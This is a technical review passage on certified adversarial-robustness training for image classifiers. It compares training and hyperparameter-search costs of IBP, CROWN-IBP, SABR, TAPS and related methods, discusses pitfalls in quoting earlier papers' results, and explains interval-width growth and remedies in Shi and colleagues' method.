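Their table lists 9,512.3 seconds, or 2.6 hours, and the small difference comes from rounding. IBP without the penalties takes 8,748 seconds on the same schedule, so the penalties add about 9%. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion takes 10,641 seconds. Each of its ramp-up epochs takes 78.5 seconds, then it switches to plain IBP at 54.8 seconds per epoch.

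By the same arithmetic, the paper's shorter schedule, with 1 epoch of clean training, 20 of ramp-up and 49 at the full radius, takes about 4,030 seconds. Training time also depends on how the epochs are divided between phases. Moving 40 epochs from the full radius to ramp-up would add about 950 seconds to a CROWN-IBP run.

### Was the saving 20 to 60 times?

Shi and colleagues say they cut total training cost by 20 to 60 times compared with earlier and concurrent work. They multiplied the times of the earlier runs by four because those runs used four GPUs. Xu and colleagues' CROWN-IBP run, with loss fusion, took 52,362 seconds on four GPUs for 2,000 epochs. Zhang and colleagues' run, without loss fusion, took 91,288 seconds on four GPUs for 3,200 epochs. Two other entries concern ParamRamp, an activation function with trainable parameters that Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2021.

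| Training run | Epochs | GPU-hours | Epochs relative to the short run | GPU time relative to the short run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved IBP, short schedule | 160 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Original IBP | 3,200 | 45.0 | 20 | 17.0 |
| IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 49.0 | 20 | 18.6 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | 3,200 | 101.4 | 20 | 38.4 |
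| CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 153.2 | 20 | 58.0 |

Training takes 12.5 to 20 times fewer epochs and about 17 to 58 times less GPU time. The two ranges differ because the older CROWN-IBP runs also took more GPU time per epoch. The claim covers the CROWN-IBP and ParamRamp runs but not the original IBP, which narrows the GPU-time range to 18.6 to 58.0 and matches the stated figures after rounding. Shi and colleagues estimated the upper end by multiplying the time for CROWN-IBP without loss fusion by 1.51, the overhead that Lyu and colleagues had reported. GPU time is 22 and 38 times lower than in the two ordinary CROWN-IBP runs.

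In footnotes, Shi and colleagues note that the earlier runs used four GPUs and slightly different networks. Their own networks have batch normalisation after every layer, which adds work, so on identical networks the saving might be a little larger. Multiplying the earlier times by four probably overstates the saving, since it includes any time the GPUs spent exchanging data or waiting for one another. The table also omits the GPU model used for the earlier times.

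The per-epoch timings allow a rough check of the reported speedup. Shi and colleagues say the 2,000-epoch run has 900 epochs of warmup (clean training plus ramp-up). If each warmup epoch had taken 78.5 seconds and each of the other 1,100 had taken 54.8, the run would have taken about 131,000 seconds on one RTX 2080 Ti. That is 14 times as long as the short run, rather than the reported 22, so a substantial part of the reported speedup may come from differences in hardware, software or parallel training. For the original IBP, the same check gives a speedup of 18 times, close to the 17 in the table.

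The saving also depends on what the user counts. In elapsed time, which matters to someone waiting for a result, the 2,000-epoch run took only 5.5 times as long as one short run (52,362 seconds against 9,512). The best result from the short schedule came from five runs, which took 13.2 GPU-hours in total. Counting all five reduces the saving over the 2,000-epoch run from 22 times to 4.4. That comparison is harsh, though, because their average also beat the earlier result. The shorter schedule clearly saved a lot of computation, but the exact factor is uncertain.

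### Cost per batch for each method

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues give a formula for each method's training cost. T is the cost of an ordinary training step, with one forward and one backward pass. M is the number of attack steps per batch across all restarts, and K is the number of classes. For TAPS and STAPS, which split the network in two, t is the first part's share of T.

| Method | Cost per batch | Main work |
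|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | T | One forward and one backward pass |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | (M + 1)T | Attack, then the loss on the attacked image |
| IBP | 2T | Lower and upper bounds |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | Interval bounds, then a backward bounding pass |
| SABR and MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | Attack and interval bounds |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | Intervals in the first part, one attack per class in the second |
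| STAPS | TAPS cost + (M + 1)T | The same, plus an attack to place the small box |

TAPS and its variant STAPS are the only methods here whose formulas grow with the number of classes. Suppose the second part of the network in TAPS accounts for 1% of T and the attack uses 24 steps. With 10 classes, a batch takes 1.98T + 2.5T, or about 4.5T. With 200 classes, it takes about 52T. The position of the split matters just as much. If the second part accounted for 10% of T, a batch with 10 classes would take about 27T.

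The measured training times, in seconds, are as follows. The number of epochs is the same for every method within a column.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (160 epochs, L4) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (240 epochs, RTX 2080 Ti) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 (160 epochs, L4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 28,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| IBP | 12,000 | 11,000 | 67,000 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27,000 | 21,000 | 200,000 |
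| SABR | 24,000 | 41,000 | 110,000 |
| MTL-IBP | 36,000 | 22,000 | 150,000 |
| TAPS | 110,000 | 33,000 | 280,000 |
| STAPS | 45,000 | 99,000 | 330,000 |

For CROWN-IBP, the formula predicts twice the cost of IBP. The measured ratio was 2.3 and 1.9 on CIFAR-10, but 3.0 on TinyImageNet.

The formulas are much less accurate when attacks are long. At 2/255, the attack had 8 steps and 3 restarts, so M was 24, and SABR and MTL-IBP should each have taken 13 times as long as IBP. They took 2.0 and 3.0 times as long, respectively. At 8/255, M was 30 for SABR, which should have taken 16 times as long as IBP but took 3.7 times as long. MTL-IBP used a single attack step at 8/255, again with 3 restarts, so its predicted ratio was 2.5, and the measured ratio was 2.0.

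One likely reason is that an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so it should take less time than T. That can't account for the whole gap. Even without the restarts, M would be 8 at 2/255 and the predicted ratio would be 5. The order of the methods doesn't always match the prediction either. SABR should always take slightly longer than adversarial training with the same attack, but it was faster in both CIFAR-10 settings. SABR and MTL-IBP have the same formula and used the same number of attack steps at 2/255, yet MTL-IBP took 50% longer on the same type of GPU.

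The formulas do predict some of the differences between methods. TAPS and STAPS split the network at the same place at 8/255, so their training times should differ by the time adversarial training takes. They differed by 66,000 seconds, and adversarial training took 64,000. At 2/255, TAPS took more than twice as long as STAPS because the attacked part of its network contained five ReLU layers instead of one. The formulas therefore help show which settings mainly determine training time, but they can't replace a timed run.

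Versions of a method that share a name can also differ in training time. On the short schedule of Shi and colleagues, CROWN-IBP took 1.2 times as long as plain IBP because it used its more compute-intensive bounds only during ramp-up. Kaulen and colleagues report that CTBench used those bounds throughout training, which is consistent with CROWN-IBP taking about twice as long as IBP there.

### Equal epochs are not equal computation

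All the methods at 2/255 trained for 160 epochs on an L4, so their times are directly comparable. IBP took 3.3 hours, MTL-IBP 10 hours and TAPS about 31 hours. IBP could have trained for 480 epochs, or run three times with different random seeds, in the time MTL-IBP took, and for nearly 1,500 epochs in the time TAPS took.

Training each method for the same number of epochs is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the loss, but it doesn't show which method makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Testing that would require letting the faster method use the time it saves for longer training, more tuning or a larger network.

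As with the verification times, the CTBench training times are comparable only within a column, because the columns were run on different GPUs. IBP appears to have taken less time for 240 epochs at 8/255 than for 160 epochs at 2/255, although the work per batch is the same at either radius and the longer schedule should take about 1.5 times as long. Each epoch took 46 seconds on the RTX 2080 Ti used at 8/255 and 75 seconds on the L4 used at 2/255.

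Kaulen and colleagues used one type of GPU for both CIFAR-10 settings, and their IBP search time rose roughly in proportion to the number of epochs, as expected. They trained for 160 epochs at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255, a ratio of 1.63. The searches took 96 and 159 hours, a ratio of 1.66.

### The cost of hyperparameter search

A published training time normally covers one run with hyperparameters the researchers have already chosen. Finding those hyperparameters can take hundreds of times as much computing time. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials for each method and setting, and each trial trained a network and scored it with fast verifiers. The table gives the total H100 GPU hours they reported for these searches.

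| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 159 | 758 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 457 | 1,568 |
| SABR | 227 | 297 | 1,495 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 340 | 1,577 |

The search for MTL-IBP at 2/255 took 237 hours, or about 47 minutes per trial. All the searches in the table took roughly 7,500 hours in total, or 314 days on a single GPU. This excludes the time spent verifying the selected networks, which for MTL-IBP at 2/255 was more than five times as long as the search.

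Methods given the same number of trials can use different amounts of compute. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's search used about 2.5 times as much GPU time as IBP's, enough for about 740 IBP trials. CROWN-IBP used the most GPU time on CIFAR-10, partly because Kaulen and colleagues ran it there without loss fusion after finding that this generally gave better results. Its hours therefore don't apply to the version in CTBench, which uses loss fusion and takes less GPU time.

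Stopping a search early would save some computing time. Kaulen and colleagues divided each search into three runs of 100 trials and found that 50 trials per run usually gave a good approximation of the final results, but in some cases important improvements appeared only after 75 trials. They advise anyone with limited computing time to shorten the verification time limit before cutting the number of trials.

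CTBench gives training times for single runs, but its results also depended on extensive tuning. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues list seven strengths of weight regularisation, four weights for the robust part of the loss, three training radii and three values of α. Training all 252 combinations at 10 hours each would take 2,520 hours on an L4. They say they narrowed the search where they could, so the true figure may be lower. Kaulen and colleagues put the number of evaluations in CTBench at up to 250.

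Even a method that needs little tuning takes some compute beyond the final training run. Shi and colleagues used one penalty strength for all their main CIFAR-10 results, and they argue that users needn't search for a new value each time. To test how much the choice mattered, they tried five values with five runs each. At 2.6 hours per run, those 25 runs took about 66 GPU-hours, more than the single 2,000-epoch CROWN-IBP run that their method was meant to replace.

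### The cost of a teacher network

Some methods need another trained network before certified training can begin. AD-CERT, introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same design as the network to be certified, the student. Its loss resembles that of MTL-IBP, but the teacher's output takes the place of the correct label in the attack term:

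loss = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ) + α × IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

The paper gives the computation per batch as (M + 2)T + F, where F is one forward pass through the teacher. This includes running the teacher but not training it. The runtime table also has no entry for teachers and lists one training time per setting: 26,600 seconds for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 15,900 at 8/255 and 89,700 for TinyImageNet. All three are shorter than the CTBench times for MTL-IBP, even though AD-CERT's formula adds the teacher's forward pass to MTL-IBP's. Hardware probably explains the shorter times, since AD-CERT ran on a slice of an A100 GPU.

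CTBench timings give a better idea of the missing training time, because Mao and colleagues trained the adversarial networks and MTL-IBP on the same type of GPU in each setting. For 2/255 and TinyImageNet, AD-CERT used ready-made adversarial networks from CTBench as teachers. These took 28,000 and 100,000 seconds to train, compared with 36,000 and 150,000 for MTL-IBP. If an AD-CERT student takes about as long to train as an MTL-IBP network, including the teacher raises the total training time by 78% for 2/255 and 67% for TinyImageNet.

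For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT experiments used a new teacher trained for 30 epochs with EDAC, a form of adversarial training that takes more compute. A 240-epoch EDAC run in CTBench took 130,000 seconds. At the same time per epoch, 30 epochs would take about 16,000 seconds, or roughly three-quarters of the time for MTL-IBP. This estimate is rough because the attack settings may differ. Choosing the teacher also took compute, because the experiments compared four candidates, two of them trained for 240 epochs.

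A comparison could reasonably leave out the teacher's training, because anyone who downloads an existing network doesn't have to train it, and one teacher can serve many students. The AD-CERT experiments reused teachers to compare several distillation methods, and a search over α needs only one teacher however many values it covers. But a group working on a new dataset would have to train a teacher first. A fair comparison with MTL-IBP could list the compute used to train the teacher separately and state how many students shared that teacher.

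The training cost of a method that modifies an already trained network should include the earlier training. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) starts from an adversarially trained network, replaces some of its ReLUs with linear functions, and then fine-tunes it with more adversarial training. The linear functions make the network easier to verify because they need no approximation, and the method improves certified robustness without certified training. The fine-tuning time alone would understate the method's cost, because it uses the first network both as a starting point and to choose which ReLUs to replace.

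## Tables that quote results from earlier papers

Most papers on certified training compare the new method with older ones in a single table, with most rows copied from earlier papers. In the main results table for SABR, by Müller and colleagues, five of the 21 rows are for SABR and the other 16 repeat published figures. Two of the older methods, COLT (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) and IBP-R (De Palma and colleagues, 2022), combine attacks with bounds. The rows for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet follow, with accuracies converted to errors in per cent.

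| Dataset and radius | Method | Source of the figure | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | COLT | Balunovic and Vechev | 21.6 | 39.5 |
| | CROWN-IBP | Zhang and colleagues | 28.48 | 46.03 |
| | IBP | Shi and colleagues | 33.16 | 47.15 |
| | IBP-R | De Palma and colleagues | 21.81 | 38.03 |
| | SABR | Müller and colleagues | 20.76 | 37.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | COLT | Balunovic and Vechev | 48.3 | 72.5 |
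| | CROWN-IBP | Xu and colleagues | 53.71 | 66.62 |
| | IBP | Shi and colleagues | 51.06 | 65.03 |
| | IBP-R | De Palma and colleagues | 48.57 | 72.13 |
| | SABR | Müller and colleagues | 47.62 | 64.87 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | Shi and colleagues | 74.38 | 82.07 |
| | IBP | Shi and colleagues | 74.08 | 82.13 |
| | SABR | Müller and colleagues | 71.15 | 79.54 |

This layout is typical. It has no columns for epochs, training time, verifier or number of runs, and the caption names a verifier only for the new results. For each older method, Müller and colleagues took the best published result on any architecture, so "CROWN-IBP" refers to three different things: the original version without loss fusion at 2/255, Xu and colleagues' version with loss fusion at 8/255, and a rerun by Shi and colleagues on TinyImageNet.

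The SABR rows also differ from one another. For the 2/255 network only, Müller and colleagues added a training step, described in an appendix, that multiplied the output interval of every unstable ReLU by 0.8. Anyone who copies that network's 37.16% into a new table will probably label it "SABR" without mentioning the added step.

Researchers mostly quote earlier results to avoid retraining networks, but sometimes they have no choice. When Müller and colleagues wanted to check older networks with their own verifier, they had to leave out IBP-R because neither its code nor its networks were public.

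### Six quoted results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Shi and colleagues give more detail about the results they quote than most authors do. They list the total epochs and warmup length next to each result and add footnotes where a result needs explaining. The notes in the last column below come partly from those footnotes and partly from other papers.

| Quoted result | Epochs | Standard error (%) | Verified error (%) | Notes |
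|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 50.51 | 68.44 | Extra loss on attacked images |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 54.02 | 66.94 | Best of three loss weightings |
| CROWN-IBP, Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 53.71 | 66.62 | Loss fusion |
| COLT, Balunovic and Vechev | 800 | 48.3 | 72.5 | Layer-by-layer training, exact solver |
| IBP with ParamRamp, Lyu and colleagues | 3,200 | 55.28 | 67.09 | Trainable activation, tighter verifier |
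| CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp, Lyu and colleagues | 3,200 | 51.94 | 65.08 | Trainable activation, tighter verifier |

(A seventh row, at 64.90%, is for a network of a very different design, built from ℓ∞-distance neurons.)

The most important footnote concerns IBP's verified error of 68.44%. Zhang and colleagues asked Gowal and colleagues about this result and learned that it required an additional loss on attacked images, similar to the one later built into MTL-IBP. Without that loss, IBP's verified error was 73.52%. The training loss in Gowal and colleagues' paper doesn't include this term, so readers could not have known about it. The term lowers verified error by about 5 points, more than three times the 1.50-point difference between 68.44% and CROWN-IBP's 66.94%.

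Zhang and colleagues also retrained IBP without the attack loss, using the same network design, schedule and loss weighting as for their best CROWN-IBP network. This rerun reached a verified error of 71.22%. CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP is therefore 1.50 points against the published figure, 4.28 against the rerun and 6.58 against the other figure without the attack loss. The rerun gives the fairest comparison of the two training methods, and its lead is nearly three times the one in the quoted rows.

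Both groups trained for 3,200 epochs, but the number of weight updates differed. Gowal and colleagues used batches of 1,600 images, which gives 100,000 updates. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which gives about 156,000, and they lowered the learning rate later in training. They found that their schedule improved both methods by about a percentage point.

The 66.94% for CROWN-IBP has no footnote, though it is one of three results that Zhang and colleagues obtained by weighting the ordinary loss differently. Another of the three networks had a verified error of 69.55% but a standard error of only 45.47%, 8.55 points lower than the quoted network's. Someone who cares about standard accuracy might well prefer that network, but a table that lists only the lowest verified error leaves it out.

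Xu and colleagues' result is 0.32 points lower, with 1,200 fewer epochs. They also used loss fusion and a network with batch normalisation after some of its layers. It isn't clear that the 0.32-point gap reflects a real difference, because hardware alone can shift the result by about that much. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their own run on GPUs instead of Google's TPU chips, they got a verified error of 67.11% instead of 66.94%, and they put the usual difference between GPUs and TPUs at about half a point.

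COLT differs from the others in nearly everything. Balunovic and Vechev trained the network layer by layer, for 800 epochs in total. Shi and colleagues mention this in their footnote, but not the verifier, which was an exact solver according to Müller and colleagues. The verifier doesn't explain COLT's high error. When Müller and colleagues checked the published network again with MN-BaB, the network's certified accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 27.60%. Its error under attack was 68.19%, so no verifier could bring its verified error below that. Xu and colleagues' network has a verified error of 66.62%, so it is more robust on these test images. COLT does have the lowest standard error of the six, 5.4 points below that of Xu and colleagues' network.

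Lyu and colleagues changed the activation function and also tested their networks with tighter bounds than IBP. Their CROWN-IBP result is 1.86 points below that of Zhang and colleagues, and either change could have contributed. MN-BaB, a tighter verifier, lowered the verified error of Shi and colleagues' IBP network by only 0.33 points at this radius, so tighter bounds probably don't explain most of the 1.86-point difference. However, a network with a different activation function may respond differently to a tighter verifier.

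The table below lists what is known to differ between pairs of results.

| Pair | Gap (points) | Known differences |
|---|---|---|
| ParamRamp with IBP and with CROWN-IBP | 2.01 | Training bounds |
| CROWN-IBP with and without ParamRamp | 1.86 | Activation function, verifier |
| IBP with and without ParamRamp | 1.35 | Activation function, verifier, attack loss |
| IBP and the original CROWN-IBP | 1.50 | Training bounds, attack loss, batch size, learning-rate schedule |
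| The two CROWN-IBP results without ParamRamp | 0.32 | Epochs, loss fusion, batch normalisation, hardware |
| COLT and Xu and colleagues' CROWN-IBP | 5.88 | Training method, epochs, verifier |

The two results in the first pair come from the same paper and differ in only one known respect. The results in every other pair differ in at least two, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the gap each difference accounts for.

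A quoted result shows that someone trained a network with that verified error at that radius, whichever sound verifier they used. If a new method beats every quoted result, it has produced a network with a better guarantee than any of those quoted, which is useful to anyone who wants the best available network. But the comparison doesn't show that the new loss function caused the improvement, or that the older methods couldn't have done as well with the same verifier and schedule.

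### TinyImageNet at 1/255

For TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues quote one earlier result, a verified error of 84.14% from Xu and colleagues after 800 epochs. Shi and colleagues' own best result was 82.36% after 80 epochs. The new method looks better on both measures, with a tenth of the epochs and a verified error 1.78 points lower.

The two results differ in more than the number of epochs. Xu and colleagues trained with CROWN-IBP, while Shi and colleagues used their improved IBP. Müller and colleagues mention that they cropped the images to 56 by 56 pixels, as Xu and colleagues had, and that Shi and colleagues had not. The network may also have been different. Shi and colleagues obtained 82.36% with CNN-7, but they don't say in the caption which network produced the 84.14%, and a footnote gives the size of Xu and colleagues' Wide-ResNet as five times theirs.

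The older network also has the lower standard error, 72.18% against 74.29%. Neither result beats the other on both measures, so both could lie on the same Pareto front. The comparison does show that 80 epochs are enough to reach 82.36%, the main point of Shi and colleagues' paper.

The next published improvement has similar problems. SABR's verified error of 79.54% is 2.59 points below the figure quoted for IBP. But Müller and colleagues trained SABR for 180 epochs on cropped images and certified it with MN-BaB, while Shi and colleagues trained IBP for 80 epochs on uncropped images and certified it with plain interval bounds. A SABR run took 57 hours and 24 minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti, nearly six times as long as the IBP run on the same GPU model.

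### Checking the published networks with one verifier

If an older method's trained network is public, running a newer verifier on it removes one of these differences without any new training. Müller and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in an appendix, using MN-BaB for every network. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Radius | Network | In the main table | With MN-BaB for all |
|---|---|---|---|
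| 2/255 | COLT | 60.5 | 61.02 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 58.19 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 62.57 |
| 8/255 | COLT | 27.5 | 27.60 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 34.97 | 35.30 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 35.13 | 35.25 |

At 2/255, SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP shrinks from 8.87 points to 4.38, so about half of the lead in the main table came from the choice of verifier. The rest is a real difference between the networks. Attacks showed that the CROWN-IBP network could be robust on at most 59.58% of the test images, less than the 62.57% that MN-BaB certified for SABR.

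At 8/255, the order reverses and IBP leads by 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000. Müller and colleagues conclude from their main table that SABR improves on every existing method on all the common benchmarks, but their appendix doesn't support that for certified accuracy at this radius. They acknowledge in the appendix that the IBP network matches SABR, and point out that IBP's standard accuracy is 3 points lower. SABR's advantage in standard accuracy is much better evidence for it than the 0.16 points in the main table.

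The check has limits. The SABR networks in the two tables don't seem to be the same, since their standard accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point. No IBP network was available at 2/255. The published CROWN-IBP networks had lower standard accuracy than reported in the paper, by 0.25 points at 2/255 and 0.57 points at 8/255. Müller and colleagues tried both the final and the "best" saved versions of these networks and used the better one.

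They also say that the CROWN-IBP networks were originally verified with plain interval bounds. That is wrong at 2/255, where Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote that they used the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds. The error doesn't affect the measured gain from MN-BaB, but such mistakes would be less likely if every results table had a column for the verifier.

### What the original papers disclose

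Most of the information missing from the tables is in the original papers, usually in an appendix. The table below covers the CIFAR-10 experiments in four of those papers.

| Paper | Epochs | Training hardware | Training time | Verifier | Time limit per image | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (IBP) | 3,200 | 32 TPU cores | Not given | IBP and an exact solver | 10 minutes for the solver | Handwritten digits only |
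| Zhang and colleagues (CROWN-IBP) | 3,200 | 32 TPU cores, or four RTX 2080 Ti | 25.4 hours on the four GPUs | CROWN-IBP at 2/255, IBP at 8/255 | Not needed | Handwritten digits only |
| Shi and colleagues (improved IBP) | 160 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 2.6 hours | IBP | Not needed | Five with CNN-7 |
| Müller and colleagues (SABR) | 160 at 2/255, 180 at 8/255 | One GPU, of several models | 7.1 and 7.3 hours on an RTX 2080 Ti | MN-BaB | Not listed | None listed |

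All four papers give epochs, hardware and verifier. Repeated runs are the least well reported, since only Shi and colleagues list them for CIFAR-10. Müller and colleagues also omit the time limit for verifying SABR. They say that verification took around 28 hours for CIFAR-10, an average of 10 seconds per image, but nobody can repeat the test exactly without the limit.

Some tables also quote training times. In their cost comparison, Shi and colleagues attribute 45 GPU-hours to the original IBP, although Gowal and colleagues trained it on TPUs and gave no time for CIFAR-10. The figure matches a measurement by Zhang and colleagues, who timed IBP on four RTX 2080 Ti cards.

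The appendices also contain results that would change how a reader sees the quoted ones, but quoted tables include only the successful runs. Gowal and colleagues mention that training for 350 epochs with batches of 50 gave a verified error of 71.70% at 8/255. A reader who sees only "3,200 epochs" next to the 68.44% would not know that about a ninth of the epochs gave an error only a few points higher. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized networks with IBP at 8/255 under one of their loss weightings. The best reached 74.84%, but training failed for the worst, which ended at 97.93%.

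Researchers can also leave out qualifications when they copy figures from earlier papers. Gowal and colleagues quote a verified error of 73.33% from Dvijotham and colleagues and note in a footnote that it was measured at 7.65/255, slightly below the usual 8/255. Zhang and colleagues list the same 73.33% under 8/255 without the footnote. Gowal and colleagues also note that a result they quote on handwritten digits was measured on only 1,000 images instead of 10,000, and Zhang and colleagues omit that note too.

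Results can change between versions of a paper. Müller and colleagues quote Shi and colleagues' IBP result on TinyImageNet as 17.87% certified accuracy, which is a verified error of 82.13%. The final version of Shi and colleagues' paper gives 82.36%. Müller and colleagues cite that paper under a different title, so they probably took the number from an earlier version.

### The case for quoting

Rerunning every method would take a lot of compute. Training the five long-schedule networks other than COLT once each would take about 407 GPU-hours by Shi and colleagues' estimates, compared with 2.6 for one run of their own method. Some older methods are even harder to rerun. A 2018 method by Wong and colleagues, which trains on tighter linear bounds, took 36 times as long as IBP on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network when Zhang and colleagues timed it, and Gowal and colleagues couldn't get it to work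 on their largest network. A rule against quoting would remove such methods from most comparisons, or restrict the research to groups with a lot of hardware.

Quoting can also be fairer to the original authors. They know their method best and have every reason to tune it well, while researchers with a competing method have less experience with it and benefit if it does badly. For example, Gowal and colleagues retrained the standard adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues on their own networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured an error under attack of 75.95%, whereas Madry and colleagues had reported 52.96%. Part of the gap comes from a stronger attack and part from smaller networks, and Gowal and colleagues say that their comparison holds only for the network sizes they tried. Still, a reader who saw only the rerun would have a very poor impression of the older method.

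Using identical settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair. On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that a 200-epoch schedule that suited CROWN-IBP made IBP worse by 1 to 2 points, so they kept the original 100-epoch schedule for IBP. Training both methods for 200 epochs would have overstated the advantage of their own method, CROWN-IBP.

These arguments justify quoting results, but not omitting how the original authors obtained them. Copying the number of epochs and the verifier's name from an appendix takes a few minutes, and rechecking a published network takes hours of verification but no training. When they have the compute for a rerun, authors can print its result beside the published figure, as Gowal and colleagues did. For the method of Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they list a verified error of 49.96% from their own run and 46.11% from the literature.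 Their IBP network, at 49.98%, is about the same as the rerun but clearly worse than the published result, and they conclude that IBP performs worse in this setting.

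## Controlled runs with the same network and the same number of epochs

Retraining older methods alongside a new one removes many of the differences that are not visible in tables of quoted results. In 2021, Shi and colleagues trained the same networks for the same number of epochs with IBP, CROWN-IBP and their own improved IBP. Their results no longer show which method is best, because CTBench now builds their improvements into every certified method. The experiment is still a good example of a controlled comparison, and the paper is detailed enough to show where the design works and where it falls short.

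### Why ramp-ups were long

The aim was to show that certified training didn't need thousands of epochs. Earlier schedules had spent about half their epochs on clean training and a slow ramp-up of the radius from zero. Gowal and colleagues considered the slow ramp-up necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' 3,200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, clean training took 320 epochs and the ramp-up 1,600.

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that IBP didn't converge on handwritten digits when the radius grew 2.5 times as fast as in Gowal and colleagues' schedule. Even at the original pace, the verified error of an IBP run on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs, although its standard error had quickly fallen to about 20%.

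Shi and colleagues found that training was difficult because interval bounds grow extremely wide in an untrained network and IBP training then makes too many neurons inactive.

### How intervals widen from layer to layer

Under the interval rule for linear layers, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With n inputs and random weights, this width averages n · E|W| times the width of one input, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

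ReLU then halves the average width. An interval of width Δ centred at c keeps its full width if it lies above zero and shrinks to a point if it lies below. If it straddles zero, a width of c + Δ/2 remains. In an untrained network, a centre at c is as likely as one at −c, and the widths that remain in those two cases always add up to Δ. The average is therefore Δ/2. Putting the two steps together gives the growth in width from one layer to the next, measured before the ReLU:

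E(Δᵢ) / E(Δᵢ₋₁) = (n/2) · E|W|

Earlier work on certified training initialised weights in the same way as ordinary training. For Xavier initialisation, a common default, Shi and colleagues give the growth as √n/4. This corresponds to drawing each weight uniformly from −1/√n to 1/√n, which makes the average absolute weight 1/(2√n). The formula gives the following values for the hidden layers of CNN-7.

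| Layer | Inputs per neuron (n) | Growth in width |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 1.30 |
| Convolutions 2 and 3 | 576 | 6.00 each |
| Convolutions 4 and 5 | 1,152 | 8.48 each |
| Hidden fully connected layer | 32,768 | 45.25 |

Together, the factors after the first convolution widen intervals about 117,000-fold by the fully connected layer. Ordinary signals don't grow this much because positive and negative terms partly cancel, so a sum of n terms grows only with √n, and weights of around 1/√n keep it steady. Interval widths depend on absolute values, so nothing cancels and the sum grows with n.

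One test suggests that this growth matters. Kaiming initialisation, another common choice, has a growth factor of 110.85 at the fully connected layer. When Shi and colleagues used it for plain IBP on CIFAR-10, the mean verified error was 68.07%, compared with 67.01% for Xavier initialisation.

### The drift towards inactive neurons

A neuron is inactive on an image if its upper bound before the ReLU is zero or less. Its output is then zero for every permitted change to the image, so its interval has no width and does not loosen the bounds in later layers. An active neuron, whose lower bound is zero or more, passes on its interval at full width. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by making neurons inactive.

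This imbalance weakens the classifier, because a neuron that is inactive on nearly every image contributes almost nothing, and almost no gradient flows back through it to change that. Shi and colleagues found that shorter ramp-ups made the imbalance worse, so shortening the schedule alone would have done harm.

### Three remedies

The new initialisation sets the growth factor to 1. For normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π), so

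(n/2) · σ√(2/π) = 1, which gives σ = √(2π)/n

For the fully connected layer, σ is about 0.00008, roughly one-fortieth of the standard deviation under Xavier initialisation. Such small weights keep the intervals narrow but also shrink the ordinary signal. Shi and colleagues think this may harm the early epochs, when the radius is small and certified training is close to ordinary training.

Batch normalisation counteracts the shrinking. It subtracts the mean of each neuron's values and divides by their standard deviation, both computed from the unmodified images in the batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Centring the values near zero also leaves more neurons active. Shi and colleagues put normalisation layers after every convolution and after the hidden fully connected layer, whereas earlier networks had them in only some places or not at all.

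The last remedy is a pair of penalties (regularisers) that apply during the ramp-up. One penalises loose bounds by comparing the average interval width at each of the m hidden layers, Δᵢ, with the width at the input, Δ₀:

L_tightness = (1/(τm)) · Σ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

With the paper's setting of τ = 0.5, one penalty applies only when a layer's intervals are on average more than twice as wide as those at the input. The other penalty compares how much active and inactive neurons contribute to a layer's mean and to its variance, and applies when either ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

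Both penalties shrink to zero as the radius reaches its target, so in the final phase the improved IBP trains on the same loss as plain IBP. On the same network, any advantage must therefore come from the weights it has at the start of that phase.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a radius of 8/255 and the paper's two schedules, one of 70 epochs with a 20-epoch ramp-up and one of 160 epochs with an 80-epoch ramp-up. All three methods used the same optimiser and batch size, and Shi and colleagues verified every network with plain interval bounds. They also gave every network full batch normalisation, so "IBP" below means IBP with Xavier initialisation and no penalties. CROWN-IBP used loss fusion.

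Besides CNN-7, they trained Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, two convolutional designs with shortcut connections that skip layers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the verified error, in per cent, over five runs for CNN-7 and three for each of the others.

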